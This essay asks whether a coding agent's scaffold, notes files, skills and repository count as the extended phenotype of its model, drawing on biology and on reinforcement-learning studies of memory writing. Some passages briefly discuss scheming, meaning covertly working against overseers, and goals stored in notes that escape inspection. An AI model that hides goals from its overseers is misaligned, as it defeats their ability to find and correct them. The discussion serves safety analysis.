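# Extended phenotype and niche construction as models for AI scaffolds and tool environments

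## The question and the example of a coding agent

In software engineering, an AI agent now commonly means a language model joined to code that lets it act. A language model alone takes in text and produces text. When it is placed in a loop of ordinary code, with programs it can run and files for keeping notes, it can read a project, run commands, look at the results and continue from there. Engineers often write this as "agent = model + harness", where the harness is everything except the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) credits a series of posts from the software company LangChain with popularizing the formula in early 2026.

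The formula doesn't specify where the second term ends. A coding agent writes notes that it will read next week, and it changes code that it will have to work with tomorrow. Are the notes and the code part of the agent? More generally, when a model works through code, tools and stored notes, where does the agent end? Biologists have argued for decades over a similar question about beaver dams, burrows and termite mounds, and they have developed tests for deciding it.

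The answer matters for AI safety because it affects what people test, what they correct and what they attribute goals to. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, also treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment, so a good result for the bare model does not automatically carry over. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that controls that block a dangerous action usually leave in place the stored memory or workflow that led to it, so the agent can attempt the action again. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model lacks the ability to scheme, that is, to work covertly against its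 overseers. The reviewers object that the argument largely treats the system as a base model plus human oversight, when it should specify where goals originate and how they change. If a goal is stored in a notes file, people who inspect only the model may never find it.

Existing definitions of "agent" disagree about the agent's boundary. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) includes goals and memory in its definition, so a language model that keeps nothing between conversations is not an agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability, identifies an AI agent over time by the continuity of its goals, whatever physical thing carries them. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, call the line between agent and environment a design choice that affects performance, and expressly decline to make a stronger claim about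 what the agent really is. That position is sensible for someone building a system, who can draw the line wherever the system works best. It is less helpful after an accident, when somebody has to work out which part of an existing system to change.

### Model, scaffold, tool and memory store

The model is the trained neural network, defined by its weights, the numbers set in training. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, notes that a model has no memory between calls and no loop. A model can produce a request to run a command, but something else has to run it. *Language Models will be Scaffolds* uses the term more broadly, defining a language model as any probabilistic function from text to text, which would include a network wrapped in code. That usage has history behind it, but it leaves no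 word for the network alone, and the comparison with biology needs one.

The scaffold is the code and instructions around the model that determine when it runs, what it sees and what happens to its output. Many engineers call this the harness. Anthropic's *Glossary* for its coding product puts it in one line: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word from armour to the tack of a draught horse and on to software testing, and then offers four conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient:

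- a loop of reasoning, action and observation;
- an interface through which the model can perceive and alter something outside itself;
- active management of what enters and leaves the model's view;
- at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience.

Real systems don't quite fit these conditions. Barbaste and colleagues count Mini-SWE-Agent, a program of about 100 lines, as a harness, but it lets its whole history accumulate in the model's context, which on a strict reading would fail the third condition.

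Some writers distinguish "scaffold" from "harness", but in different ways. For Hugging Face, scaffolding is what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and the harness is the machinery that runs it. Barbaste and colleagues, where they need a distinction, use "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product that contains it. Others distinguish the two by timing, with engineers assembling the scaffold beforehand and the harness executing it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that this last distinction doesn't hold in practice, because running systems keep reassembling the scaffold's contents. Since there is no agreed distinction, one word can cover both, and "scaffold" avoids confusion with an evaluation harness, the separate software that sets an agent tasks and grades the results.

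A tool is a program or service that the model can call through the scaffold, such as a search engine. The easiest way to tell a tool from the scaffold is by the direction of the call, since the scaffold calls the model and the model calls the tool. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the scaffold passes it to the right program, and the result becomes part of the model's next input.

A memory store consists of files or databases, outside the weights, that the system writes to and reads from later. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes internal memory, which is held in the weights and in the temporary states of a running network and is not part of a memory store.

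These four terms overlap, and more careful definitions would not remove the overlap. A model may write to its memory store by calling a tool, while the scaffold reads the same store at the start of the next session and gives the contents to the model as though they were instructions. The store is then both a tool and part of the scaffold. Similarly, when a model hands a subtask to a second model, it calls the second model like a tool, but it also helps determine what the second model sees, as a scaffold does. The boundary of "memory" is also unclear. Huang and colleagues classify reusable skills as procedural memory, while Zhou and colleagues hold that a pattern in past experience stops being memory once the system has turned it into explicit guidance.

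### One agent in six parts

Commercial coding agents are similar enough that a single composite can represent them. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven and found that each had to make design choices about the same seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety controls, coordination of sub-agents, and ways for users to extend the agent. For a comparison with biology, it is more useful to divide the composite into six parts according to who makes them and how long they last.

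1. The weights. Training sets them, and ordinary work on a task does not alter them. One set of weights can serve millions of users with different projects.

2. The scaffold code and the system prompt, the standing instructions that come ahead of any user's request. Engineers write both, and they revise them much more often than anyone retrains a model. Such a revision can change the agent's behaviour while the weights stay exactly as they were, which is why *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) holds the model constant across 35 releases in order to isolate what the harness contributes.

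3. The shell, a general tool that runs typed commands on a computer. People wrote it for people, long before language models existed. Mini-SWE-Agent has no other tool, whereas Claude Code has 43.

4. A notes file that the model writes for later sessions. Claude Code has a feature of this kind, and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes its contents as build commands, debugging insights, preferences and the like. The scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes at the start of every session. The notes inform the model without binding it; to block an action for certain, a user has to set a rule in the scaffold. Claude Code also reads an instruction file that people write, which has more in common with part 2, although a user can have the model draft that file as well.

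5. A library of reusable procedures that the model has written. Engineers call such procedures skills. Where a tool performs one action, a skill packages what is needed to reach a goal, for example how to investigate a bug, form a hypothesis and write the fix. Nine of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied support skills in a common file format. People write many of them, but the July 2026 edition of the study also records the first skills in its sample that agents had written. A skill enters the model's view only when a task calls for it, and it can move from one agent to another.

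6. The code repository that the agent changes, meaning the project's files together with their history. It belongs to the user, and changing it is the purpose of the work. Other programmers and other programs may be changing it too.

Suppose that on Monday a programmer asks this agent to repair a payroll program that miscounts the days in leap years. The scaffold (2) joins the system prompt, the notes (4), the titles of the procedures in the library (5) and the programmer's request into one text and sends it to the network (1). The network returns a request to run the project's tests. The scaffold checks that the user permits this, passes the command to the shell (3), adds the output to the text and runs the network again. After a few dozen rounds, the repository (6) contains a corrected date function. The tests had failed until someone started a database, so the model has added a line about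 the database to its notes. It has also written up how it found the date error as a procedure.

On Thursday the programmer opens a new session. The model no longer has Monday's conversation in its context, but the note, the procedure and the altered repository remain. The company may also have replaced the model with a newer one, which will read its predecessor's notes. Suppose one of those notes is bad: "skip the slow tests, they always fail." If the new model skips them and a fault gets through, it will have followed a note that it might never have written itself, and the model that did write it will no longer be in use.

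One can at least measure how much the note contributed. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) does this for office assistants by running the same request with and without stored memory. It attributes a violation to the memory only if the run with memory is unsafe, the run without it is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved. This establishes the cause of a particular failure, but not whether the memory belongs to the agent or is just something the agent came across.

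### The biological vocabulary, and four readings

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring in copies. Suppose a gene that affects how hard a beaver's front teeth grow has two variants, or alleles. Beavers with the allele for harder teeth fell trees faster, get through the winter in better condition and leave more young, so after many generations most beavers carry it. This is natural selection, in which one allele becomes more common than another because of its effects.

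Those effects are the gene's phenotype, and they are always defined by comparison with an alternative allele. Thousands of genes help to build a tooth, so calling one a gene "for" hard teeth means only that replacing this allele with its alternative would make the teeth softer, other things being equal. The hard teeth are also an adaptation, because they exist as a result of earlier hard teeth having helped the alleles behind them to spread. If the iron that hardens the enamel also turns it orange, the colour is part of the phenotype, but it is an adaptation only if being orange also helped those alleles to spread.

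Biologists use a more general word, replicator, for anything that is copied and whose variants can differ in how often they are copied. Genes are the chief example. The definition doesn't mention DNA, so a computer file could meet it, which is why the vocabulary might apply to software.

A beaver's teeth are part of its body, while its dam is outside it. Loosely, a coding agent's weights are like the teeth, and its other five parts are like the dam. There are four possible ways to interpret those five parts.

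- They are effects of the model, as a dam is an effect of beaver genes that reaches beyond the beaver's body (an "extended phenotype").
- They are an environment that the model alters and that then bears on what happens to it, as the pond behind a dam does for beavers ("niche construction").
- They are parts of a larger agent in which the model is one component, as one might count beaver and dam together as a single working system.
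- They are things with a line of descent of their own, as a virus in a beaver has its own ancestry even though the beaver's cells do the copying.

Biologists call an entity like that virus a scaffolded reproducer, though their use of "scaffold" is unrelated to the engineers'. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* brings the two uses together in an essay that tentatively applies the biologists' categories of reproduction to agency, including language models in their scaffolds. Also, no single reading has to fit the whole agent, since different readings could easily suit the shell and the notes file. The same file might even be both an effect of one model and part of the next model's environment.

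## What makes a structure an extended phenotype

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the claim that a dam is an effect of beaver genes in the same sense that a tooth is in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). The book treats adaptations as being for the benefit of replicators, chiefly genes, rather than the animals that carry them. Selection acts on genes "by proxy", as Dawkins puts it, through their phenotypic effects. He argued that biologists had no good reason to count only effects on an animal's own body and behaviour as phenotypic.

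### Why the skin is no place to stop

Genes carry the information for making proteins, and all their other effects come about through a chain of further causes. For example, a protein changes how a cell responds to its neighbours, the cells form a tissue of a certain shape, and eventually one animal has a longer tail than another. Chains that end in behaviour also run through nerves and muscles. In *Not Your Parents' Web of Life*, a review of the book, Shalizi stresses that nobody could work out an animal's traits from a complete inventory of its genes.

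A gene is "for" a trait, such as the beaver's hard teeth, only in the sense that its alleles make a difference to that trait. This definition doesn't limit how many steps lie between the allele and the trait, or where they take place. The larva of the caddis fly lives on stream beds in a tube it makes by cementing small stones together. Suppose that larvae with one allele pick darker stones than larvae with the alternative. The allele changes a protein, which changes something in the larva's eyes or nerves, so the larva passes over pale stones and builds a dark house. An allele that darkens an animal's skin also acts through proteins and cells. The chain to the dark house is longer and ends outside the body, but anyone who accepts that there are alleles for dark skin has no good reason to deny that there could be alleles for dark houses. If the colour hides the animal from fish, both kinds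 of allele spread for the same reason.

The skin is arguably still a real boundary, since the cells of a body usually descend from one fertilised egg and the stones don't. Dawkins agrees that discrete organisms need explaining, and he devotes his last chapter to why genes are grouped in them at all. He claims only that the skin makes no difference to whether selection can favour an allele through a given effect. That seems right, but it doesn't establish any other limit on what counts as phenotype. A dam makes a pond, the pond attracts frogs, the frogs attract herons, and a beaver allele could in principle affect each of them.

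### Artefacts, parasites and action at a distance

Dawkins begins with things that animals build, such as webs, nests, burrows and dams. Many of them do a job that a body part does in other species. In *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, a short fantasy about a future research institute, he imagines a museum that displays bowerbirds' bowers (decorated structures that males build to attract females) next to lyrebirds' tails, and the chimneys of termite mounds next to organs for exchanging heat.

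He then turns to parasites whose genes affect how another organism, the host, grows or behaves. In *Genes and Memes*, another review of the book, the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith describes two of its examples. *Nosema*, a single-celled parasite, infects larvae of the beetle *Tribolium*. The larvae grow to twice the usual size and fail to turn into adults, apparently because the parasite makes the relevant insect hormone. The worm *Polymorphus paradoxus* spends its early life in a freshwater shrimp and can develop further only if a surface-feeding duck eats the shrimp. Infected shrimps swim to the surface instead of staying at the bottom, and mallards are more likely to swallow them than uninfected ones. Dawkins counts the shrimp's swimming as a phenotype of the worm's genes. Shalizi notes that the idea matters in medicine, because a doctor would like to know, before suppressing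 a symptom, whether it is the patient's defence or something the parasite induces to its own advantage.

*Nosema* lives inside the beetle and can supply a hormone directly. A cuckoo chick is outside the reed warbler that feeds it, so it can influence the warbler only through what the bird sees and hears. Dawkins calls influence without physical contact "action at a distance", and he extends the idea to animal signals in general, including scents and songs. He concludes that an animal's behaviour tends to favour the survival of the genes for that behaviour, whether or not those genes are in the animal's own body. Shalizi advises reading this as a recommendation to look for genes that benefit, in whatever body they may be, rather than as a statement of fact. There may be no such genes to find. If he is right, researchers still need a way to tell when the search has succeeded.

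### Three conditions, a dam and an architect

The argument itself supplies such a test. For an allele to spread because of a structure, three things have to be true:

1. At least two variants of some replicator exist (the variation condition).
2. Replacing one variant with the other changes the structure, at least on average, when the other genes and the surroundings stay the same (the effect condition).
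3. That change in the structure alters how many copies the variants leave (the copying condition).

Eva Jablonka, in *From replicators to heritably varying phenotypic traits* (2004), prefers to begin with traits that vary and recur over generations, whatever causes them to recur, rather than with replicators. But the test reflects Dawkins's view, and a beaver's dam illustrates it.

Suppose that some beavers carry a "high-dam" allele and the rest carry an ordinary one. Beavers with the high-dam allele add sticks for a little longer, so their ponds are deeper on average, and a deeper pond is safer in winter. In this invented example, 52% of young beavers with the high-dam allele survive their first winter, compared with 50% of the others, and the survivors breed equally well. On average, a carrier of the high-dam allele therefore leaves 0.52/0.50 = 1.04 times as many copies of its allele as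 another beaver leaves of the ordinary one. In the simplest model, where each animal has one allele and passes it on unchanged, the ratio of high-dam to ordinary alleles grows by that factor every generation. For the high-dam allele to go from 10% to 90% of the population, the ratio has to rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, which takes about 112 generations because 1.04^112 ≈ 81. The calculation would be the same if the allele lengthened the tail and the longer tail gave the same advantage.

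Unlike a tail, a dam benefits several beavers, including some that may not carry the allele for building it high. Dawkins argues, in a passage that Shalizi quotes, that genes for building high dams will still "on average" tend to reap the benefits of high dams. If every beaver in the population lived behind a single dam, carriers would raise the water for everybody and gain no advantage over other beavers, so the allele would not spread this way, however useful the deeper water was. The allele can spread because beavers build in families and relatives share alleles, so carriers live behind carriers' dams more often than other beavers do.

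The copying condition also determines whether the frogs and herons belong to the extended phenotype. A high-dam allele may well increase the number of frogs in the valley, but unless the frogs affect how many copies of that allele beavers leave, they are only a consequence of the dam. A deeper pond may also alter selection on other beaver genes, such as those that affect swimming. Such feedback is central to the theory of niche construction, and Wells emphasizes it in *The extended phenotype(s)*, but the copying condition concerns only the alleles that account for the difference in the dam.

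Dawkins applied a similar restriction in 2004, in *Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended*, a reply to Jablonka, Kevin Laland and J. Scott Turner. He argued that a building is not part of the extended phenotype of the architect who designed it. Architects carry different alleles and design different buildings, but a building's design doesn't make its architect's alleles any more or less likely to prevail over the alternatives, so the copying condition isn't met.

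The effect condition probably fails as well, since training, clients and building codes explain most of the differences between office blocks. If an architect became rich through a famous tower and had eight children as a result, her alleles would have left more copies because of the tower. The tower would still not be their extended phenotype unless those alleles had led her to design it differently from her rivals.

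In the same reply, Dawkins reserved the term for candidate adaptations, structures that plausibly exist for the benefit of the alleles behind the variation in them. This is slightly stricter than the copying condition, which an allele for uselessly low dams would also meet by leaving fewer copies. A structure can be a candidate before anyone has shown that it is an adaptation, and for beaver dams the evidence is thin. The hostile Science 2.0 blog post *Extended Phenotype* criticizes Dawkins for offering no genetic evidence about dams and says that beavers may learn to build them. Learning alone would not rule the dam out, because alleles could affect how readily or how well a beaver learns. But the criticism about evidence is fair, and the dam in the example above meets the conditions only because the example assumes that it does.

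### A breeding experiment on burrows

The evidence is much better for the burrows of North American mice of the genus *Peromyscus*. The oldfield mouse, *P. polionotus*, digs a long entrance tunnel to a nest chamber and a second tunnel from the nest to just below the surface. If a snake comes in through the entrance, the mouse can break out through the second tunnel. The deer mouse, *P. maniculatus*, digs a short burrow without an escape tunnel. The two species are closely related enough to interbreed, so Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra, in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice* (2013), could study burrows with the methods that geneticists use for coat colour.

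The researchers first checked how much a burrow depends on its surroundings. At eight sites in the southeastern United States, the burrows of wild oldfield mice averaged 181 cm in total length. Length didn't vary significantly with the soil, but burrows were shallower where the soil contained more silt. Because depth evidently depends partly on the soil, the researchers concentrated on length. In the laboratory, they put each mouse alone in an enclosure with 700 kg of packed sand for about 46 hours, then removed it and measured a polyurethane cast of its burrow. They tested each mouse three times. Cage-raised mice that had never touched sand still dug the burrow typical of their species, so they can't have learned it from other mice.

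Weber and colleagues then crossed a female deer mouse with a male oldfield mouse. All 13 hybrids dug escape tunnels, and their entrance tunnels were about as long as those of oldfield mice, so one copy of the oldfield alleles seems to be enough. The team then mated the hybrids with deer mice, which produced 272 offspring. At each place in the genome, these offspring had an even chance of carrying one oldfield allele or none, so the share that dig like oldfield mice can be used to estimate how many places matter. If a full-length entrance tunnel required oldfield alleles at three independent places, one mouse in eight should dig one, or 34 of the 272, and 36 did. If a single place decided whether a mouse dug an escape tunnel, half should dig one, and 46% did.

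To find these places, the team compared the burrows with 526 genetic markers. They found three regions associated with the length of the entrance tunnel. An oldfield allele at any of the three added about 3 cm, and together the regions accounted for about 15% of the variation in length. Much of the variation comes from the same mouse digging differently from one trial to the next. Weber and colleagues attribute roughly 24% of the variation to genetics, in which case the three regions would explain more than half of the genetic share. Studies with a few hundred animals tend to overestimate such effects, so the true figure may be lower. A fourth region affected the escape tunnel. Mice with an oldfield allele there were on average 30% more likely to dig one, although the region accounted for only 6% of the variation. The four regions were on different chromosomes, and a mouse could inherit the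 long entrance without the escape tunnel.

A later preprint from the same laboratory comes closer to replacing one variant and nothing else. Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, used repeated crosses to move one stretch of oldfield DNA, less than 0.5% of the genome, into deer mice. Mice with one copy dug burrows averaging 13.6 cm, compared with 11.0 cm for siblings without it. The team also filmed mice digging in a transparent tube. The oldfield DNA had no significant effect on how soon a mouse started to dig or how long it continued, but hind-leg kicks, which throw loose sand backwards, made up a larger share of its digging movements, about 7.6% compared with 4.2%. The experiment shows part of the causal chain that Dawkins could only assume, from DNA through digging movements to burrow length. The stretch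 is still long enough to contain many genes, and the preprint had not been peer reviewed.

These experiments firmly establish the effect condition. They meet the variation condition in a more limited way, since the alleles come from two species that the researchers crossed. The copying condition remains open. Weber and colleagues infer past selection because the oldfield allele increased the trait in all four regions. But with only four regions, in a species that stands out for its elaborate burrows, one would expect most of the alleles to increase the trait even without selection. Neither study compared the survival of wild mice with longer and shorter burrows. *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation* (2015) lists measuring the adaptive value of burrowing in the wild among the next steps, and *Behavioral genetics and genomics* (2022) still describes the importance of burrow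 shape for survival as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is reasonable, since oldfield mice live in open country with little cover.

The evidence on the shrimps has the opposite gap. Mallards eat more of the infected ones, which is what the worm needs, so there is some direct support for the copying condition. But Maynard Smith describes a comparison between shrimps with and without worms. Meeting the effect condition would require showing that worms with different alleles make shrimps swim differently.

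### Builders with conflicting interests

Several beavers may work on one dam and carry different alleles for its height. Dawkins sees no new difficulty in this, because many genes also contribute to a single body. Geneticists already have methods for traits that depend on many genes, including cases where one gene's effect depends on another, and these methods would work equally well if the genes were in different animals.

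A structure's function is harder to identify when the animals that shape it want different things. A male bowerbird decorates his bower to attract females, but his neighbours steal the decorations and wreck the bower. *The Gene's-Eye View of Culture* (Baumard, André et al., 2023) describes experiments in which researchers gave some males extra berries, and other males then destroyed those bowers more often. Males with unlimited access to decorations displayed no more of them than usual. The number of berries on a bower is therefore neither the number that would attract the most females nor the number that would suit rivals best. The paper calls such a structure a joint phenotype and compares its final form to the result of a negotiation. An infected insect's behaviour is another example, because it depends on the insect's genes as well as the parasite's.

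Dawkins's test can handle these cases because it applies to differences, not to whole structures. If alleles in the owner affect how many berries he collects, and alleles in his neighbour affect how many disappear, the same bower can be an extended phenotype of both. But a given feature of the bower may not be the best available for either male, and it would be hard to explain from the owner's genes alone why he leaves free berries on the ground.

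### Cathedrals, writing and plastic chips

Baumard and colleagues use joint phenotypes in a larger argument and reach the opposite conclusion from Dawkins about human buildings. They hold that many cultural products, including make-up, writing, legal constitutions and the cathedral of Notre-Dame, are extended phenotypes of human genes. They consider three objections: that culture is inventive, whereas webs and dams look fixed; that people build on the work of earlier generations; and that a cathedral has thousands of makers, whose interests often conflict.

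In reply to the objection about inventiveness, they argue that some animal structures are inventive too. Bowerbirds now decorate with coins, rifle shells and plastic chips, and captive apes make nests out of shredded newspaper. Plastic chips are far too recent for selection to have favoured alleles for using them. Selection favoured alleles for brains that look for whatever attracts females, which now includes plastic. On this account, human genes also set general goals, such as status, food and communication, and build brains that search for ways to reach them. Writing is one of the ways people found. Bowerbirds also build on earlier work, by taking coloured stones from old bowers. Notre-Dame is a joint phenotype of the clergy, the king, the guilds and the people of Paris, who each wanted something different from it.

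Bowerbirds show that an animal can behave flexibly and still have an extended phenotype. Whether a feature of the bower counts as part of that phenotype depends on which difference between bowers one is trying to explain. Alleles that affect a male's interest in bright objects could well explain why one bower has many ornaments and another has none, and ornaments influence mating. But if one bower has plastic chips where another has glass, the likely reason is that different materials were lying nearby. The same allele can therefore meet the test for the presence of ornaments without meeting it for their material.

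The same distinction applies to people. An allele that made its carriers unable to plan a shelter would change what they built, and they would probably have had fewer children. Allelic differences are much less likely to explain why one cathedral has flying buttresses and another has a dome, and the choice between them is much less likely to have affected how many descendants the makers had. Even a whole practice can fail the test. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) argue that reading is probably a side effect of older mental abilities. They compare it with computer use, which spread for reasons other than users having more children than non-users.

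Baumard and colleagues answer this by attributing the adaptation to the brain's general ability to find solutions, and they state explicitly that particular cultural products need not be adaptive. They also point out that "phenotype" has no formal definition and that biologists use it as their purposes require. Their usage is legitimate, but nearly everything that people make on purpose serves some evolved goal in some way, so calling all of it extended phenotype explains very little about why one thing exists and not another. Dawkins's refusal is more useful for explaining a particular design. Make-up is a more promising case than cathedrals because it bears directly on mating, but someone would still have to find allelic differences that affect how people use it.

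A building might also be an effect of some replicator other than the architect's genes. Dawkins had already proposed that ideas can be replicators, which he called memes. In Maynard Smith's example of a limerick, the meme is the physical structure in one person's brain that represents the limerick, the spoken verse is its phenotype, and a listener who remembers the verse now has a copy. A style of roof might likewise spread because it photographs well and other architects imitate it, without helping to spread the alleles of the architect who invented it. Baumard and colleagues reject this view because they think people adapt what they find for their own purposes and seldom copy it. But Shalizi observes that the stronger the selection is, the sloppier the copying can be, so settling the question would require measuring both the strength of selection and the accuracy of copying.

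## Whether scaffolds, notes and tools are extended phenotypes of a model

Dawkins's test applies to replicators of any kind, so it could apply to software. If something in a language model plays the role that an allele plays in a beaver, then the notes, code and tools around the model might be its extended phenotype. The weights are the obvious candidate because they persist from one task to the next, companies copy them onto many machines, and training changes them according to how well the model performs.

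For a notes file, the argument needs four premises:

1. Something in the weights plays the part of an allele.
2. It comes in at least two variants.
3. Models with different variants write different notes, other things being equal.
4. Those differences affect which variant training keeps.

Premises 1 and 2 together are the variation condition, premise 3 is the effect condition, and premise 4 is the copying condition. One can test scaffold code or a repository by substituting it for the notes in these premises.

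All four premises can be true of notes, but mainly when the model learned to write them through reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

### An allele without a gene

A neural network's weights don't divide into units like genes, which geneticists can locate on a chromosome. Billions of weights jointly affect every output, and nobody can point to the ones for taking notes. Treating the entire set of weights as the only replicator, because a company copies the whole file when it copies a model, would be like treating a beaver's whole genome as a single allele.

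But an allele "for" hard teeth only has to make a difference to how hard the teeth are, and the same standard can apply to a network. Suppose two versions of a network are identical except for a small change that makes one more likely to write down commands that failed. That change can be treated as an allele, even if it is spread over many weights. The stretch of oldfield mouse DNA that lengthened deer mouse burrows probably contained many genes, but the experimenters could still treat it as one variant.

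The comparison with genes still has a weakness, because an allele usually stays the same while selection acts on it, whereas the next training step may change the same weights for an unrelated reason. The persisting unit in a network is therefore a tendency to behave in a certain way, and it has to last long enough for its effects on success to add up. Many tendencies do last that long, since training would otherwise achieve nothing.

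### One network or a population

The most serious objection is that gradient descent, the procedure by which nearly all language models learn, doesn't select among competing variants. Beavers with the high-dam allele live at the same time as beavers with the ordinary one and leave more young. Gradient descent works on a single set of weights, repeatedly moving each weight a little in the direction that improves performance. This looks more like one animal learning than a species evolving.

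In reinforcement learning, however, the variants are alternative behaviours of the same network. A language model's output is partly random, so it may write one sort of note in one attempt and another in the next. Training then requires credit assignment, which means identifying the actions that led to better results. A common algorithm, GRPO, runs the model several times from the same starting point and subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt. It then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

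*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares learning to evolution. It considers a simple learner that strengthens a response whenever it succeeds, and suggests picturing the strengths of the responses as the proportions of different types of individual in a population. Success then corresponds to fitness, and a successful response becomes more common just as a successful type of animal does. The comparison holds for a learner that tries things out, but it is weaker for pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, because pretraining pushes the network towards the word that actually came next and no rival outputs compete.

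Developers also select among real populations of networks. They save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and may test several before choosing one to release. This is selection in the ordinary sense, among variants that exist side by side. But there may be only a few dozen candidates, and they differ in thousands of ways at once, so a slightly better style of note would rarely determine which one is released. If selection shapes how models write notes, it probably does so mainly through credit assignment.

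### A style of note in numbers

Suppose a model writes notes in style A with probability p and in style B otherwise. In style A it records the command that starts the database, and in style B it records only that the tests passed. Later sessions succeed 60% of the time after a note in style A and 30% after one in style B. The average success rate is therefore 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p).

Training doesn't set p directly. In the simplest case, it adjusts a number θ, called a logit, which determines the probability through the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). When θ is 0, p is 0.5. The gradient is the rate at which average success rises as θ rises:

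gradient = p(1 − p)(0.6 − 0.3)

At p = 0.5, this is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. With a learning rate of 1, one training step adds 0.075 to θ, which raises p to about 0.519. After about 44 such steps, the model writes in style A 90% of the time.

If the scaffold deletes every note before the next session can read it, later success is the same after either style, so the difference in brackets is zero and so is the gradient. The model still writes in both styles, and its weights still determine how often, but training does not favour A. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, so p would drift by chance, as the frequency of an allele does when the allele makes no difference to survival.

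Population genetics has nearly the same formula. If 60% of animals with allele A survive to breed and 30% of those with allele B do, then in the simplest model the frequency of A changes in one generation by p(1 − p)(0.6 − 0.3), divided by the average survival rate. At p = 0.5, the frequency rises from 50% to 67%. The genetic formula gives the change in the frequency itself, however, while the training formula gives the change in θ. This makes a large difference when the better variant is rare. An allele at 1% would nearly double in frequency in one generation, but one training step would move a style from 1% to only about 1.003%. So the population objection is partly right. Reinforcement learning favours variants according to their effects, as natural selection does, but the frequencies change differently over time.

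### Whether different weights leave different notes

One could object to premise 3 that notes mostly reflect circumstances, such as the project, what went wrong that day and what the system prompt tells the model to record. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, points out that some systems in which a model appears to manage its own memory are entirely prompt-driven.

The effect condition allows for this by holding the surroundings constant, as the burrow experiments did. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable case. Andrew says in one conversation that he has adopted a dog called Buddy, and in a later one that he has adopted another called Scout. The model that manages the memory store can add, update or delete an entry, or do nothing. Before reinforcement learning, it treated the second adoption as a contradiction, deleted the entries about Buddy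 and added one about Scout. After training had changed its weights, the model was given the same conversation and updated the old entry to include both dogs.

Two models may well write different notes even under the same detailed prompt, so a prompt-driven system can also meet the effect condition. But its notes don't influence its weights.

### Whether a note's usefulness reaches the weights

Most notes become useful long after the model writes them, if ever, and by then many other things have also affected the result. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes premise 4 doubtful. If training assigns an episode's final score to every note in it, it rewards irrelevant notes whenever the episode goes well and penalizes a good note that happened to accompany a bad one.

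Natural selection doesn't isolate the effect of a single allele either, since a beaver's success depends on thousands of alleles and a good deal of luck. An allele for building higher dams spreads because its carriers do better on average. Likewise, over many episodes, irrelevant notes gain and lose credit about equally often, while useful notes gain it more often than they lose it.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *MemAgent* that even very crude credit can be enough. They trained a model to answer questions about documents too long for it to read at once. The model reads about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time and overwrites a 1,024-token memory after each portion. When it answers, it sees only the question and the memory. A program checks the answer, and the algorithm applies the resulting credit equally to every memory update.

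The trained model, with 14 billion weights, answered 80.5% of questions correctly on documents of 7,000 tokens and 71.1% on documents of 3.5 million. The model it started from, reading the text directly, fell from 75.0% at 7,000 tokens to 2.3% at 896,000. Much of that gap is due to the reading procedure rather than the training, since an untrained model that followed the same procedure also did better than direct reading. But the untrained model's accuracy still dropped substantially as documents grew longer, so the network evidently learned what to keep through reinforcement learning.

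In the Memory-R1 experiments, the reward is less direct. The memory manager changes the store, a separate answering model with fixed weights uses it to answer a question, and the manager earns a reward if the answer exactly matches the correct one. Yan and colleagues also trained the answering model, separately. They used only 152 training questions and tested the complete system on 1,307 others, all about long conversations. When the system used a Llama model with 8 billion weights, a judging model scored its answers at 62.7, compared with 45.7 for Mem0, an existing memory system whose model had no such training.

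The gain from reinforcement learning looks smaller when compared with imitation. The team also trained a version to imitate examples that GPT-5 had produced, and it scored 58.8. With a second base model, Qwen, reinforcement learning scored 61.5 and imitation scored 61.1. With PPO, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the Llama system did slightly worse than the version trained by imitation. So both rewards and imitation can teach a model to manage notes, but a model that imitates may acquire a style of note that has never helped it.

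These scores also combine the effects of better notes and better reading of them. Fei and colleagues at Tencent avoid this problem by training only the model that writes the notes. The models that answer questions and judge the answers stay fixed, so a better reward has to come from a better memory store. They also reward the writer separately for each stretch of conversation, by asking questions about the facts in it, and penalize it for storing too much. Their writer averaged 55.5% across four memory systems, compared with 54.6% when Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, wrote the notes. The margin is small and the results are Tencent's own, but the set-up isolates the effect of notes on weights better than the other experiments do.

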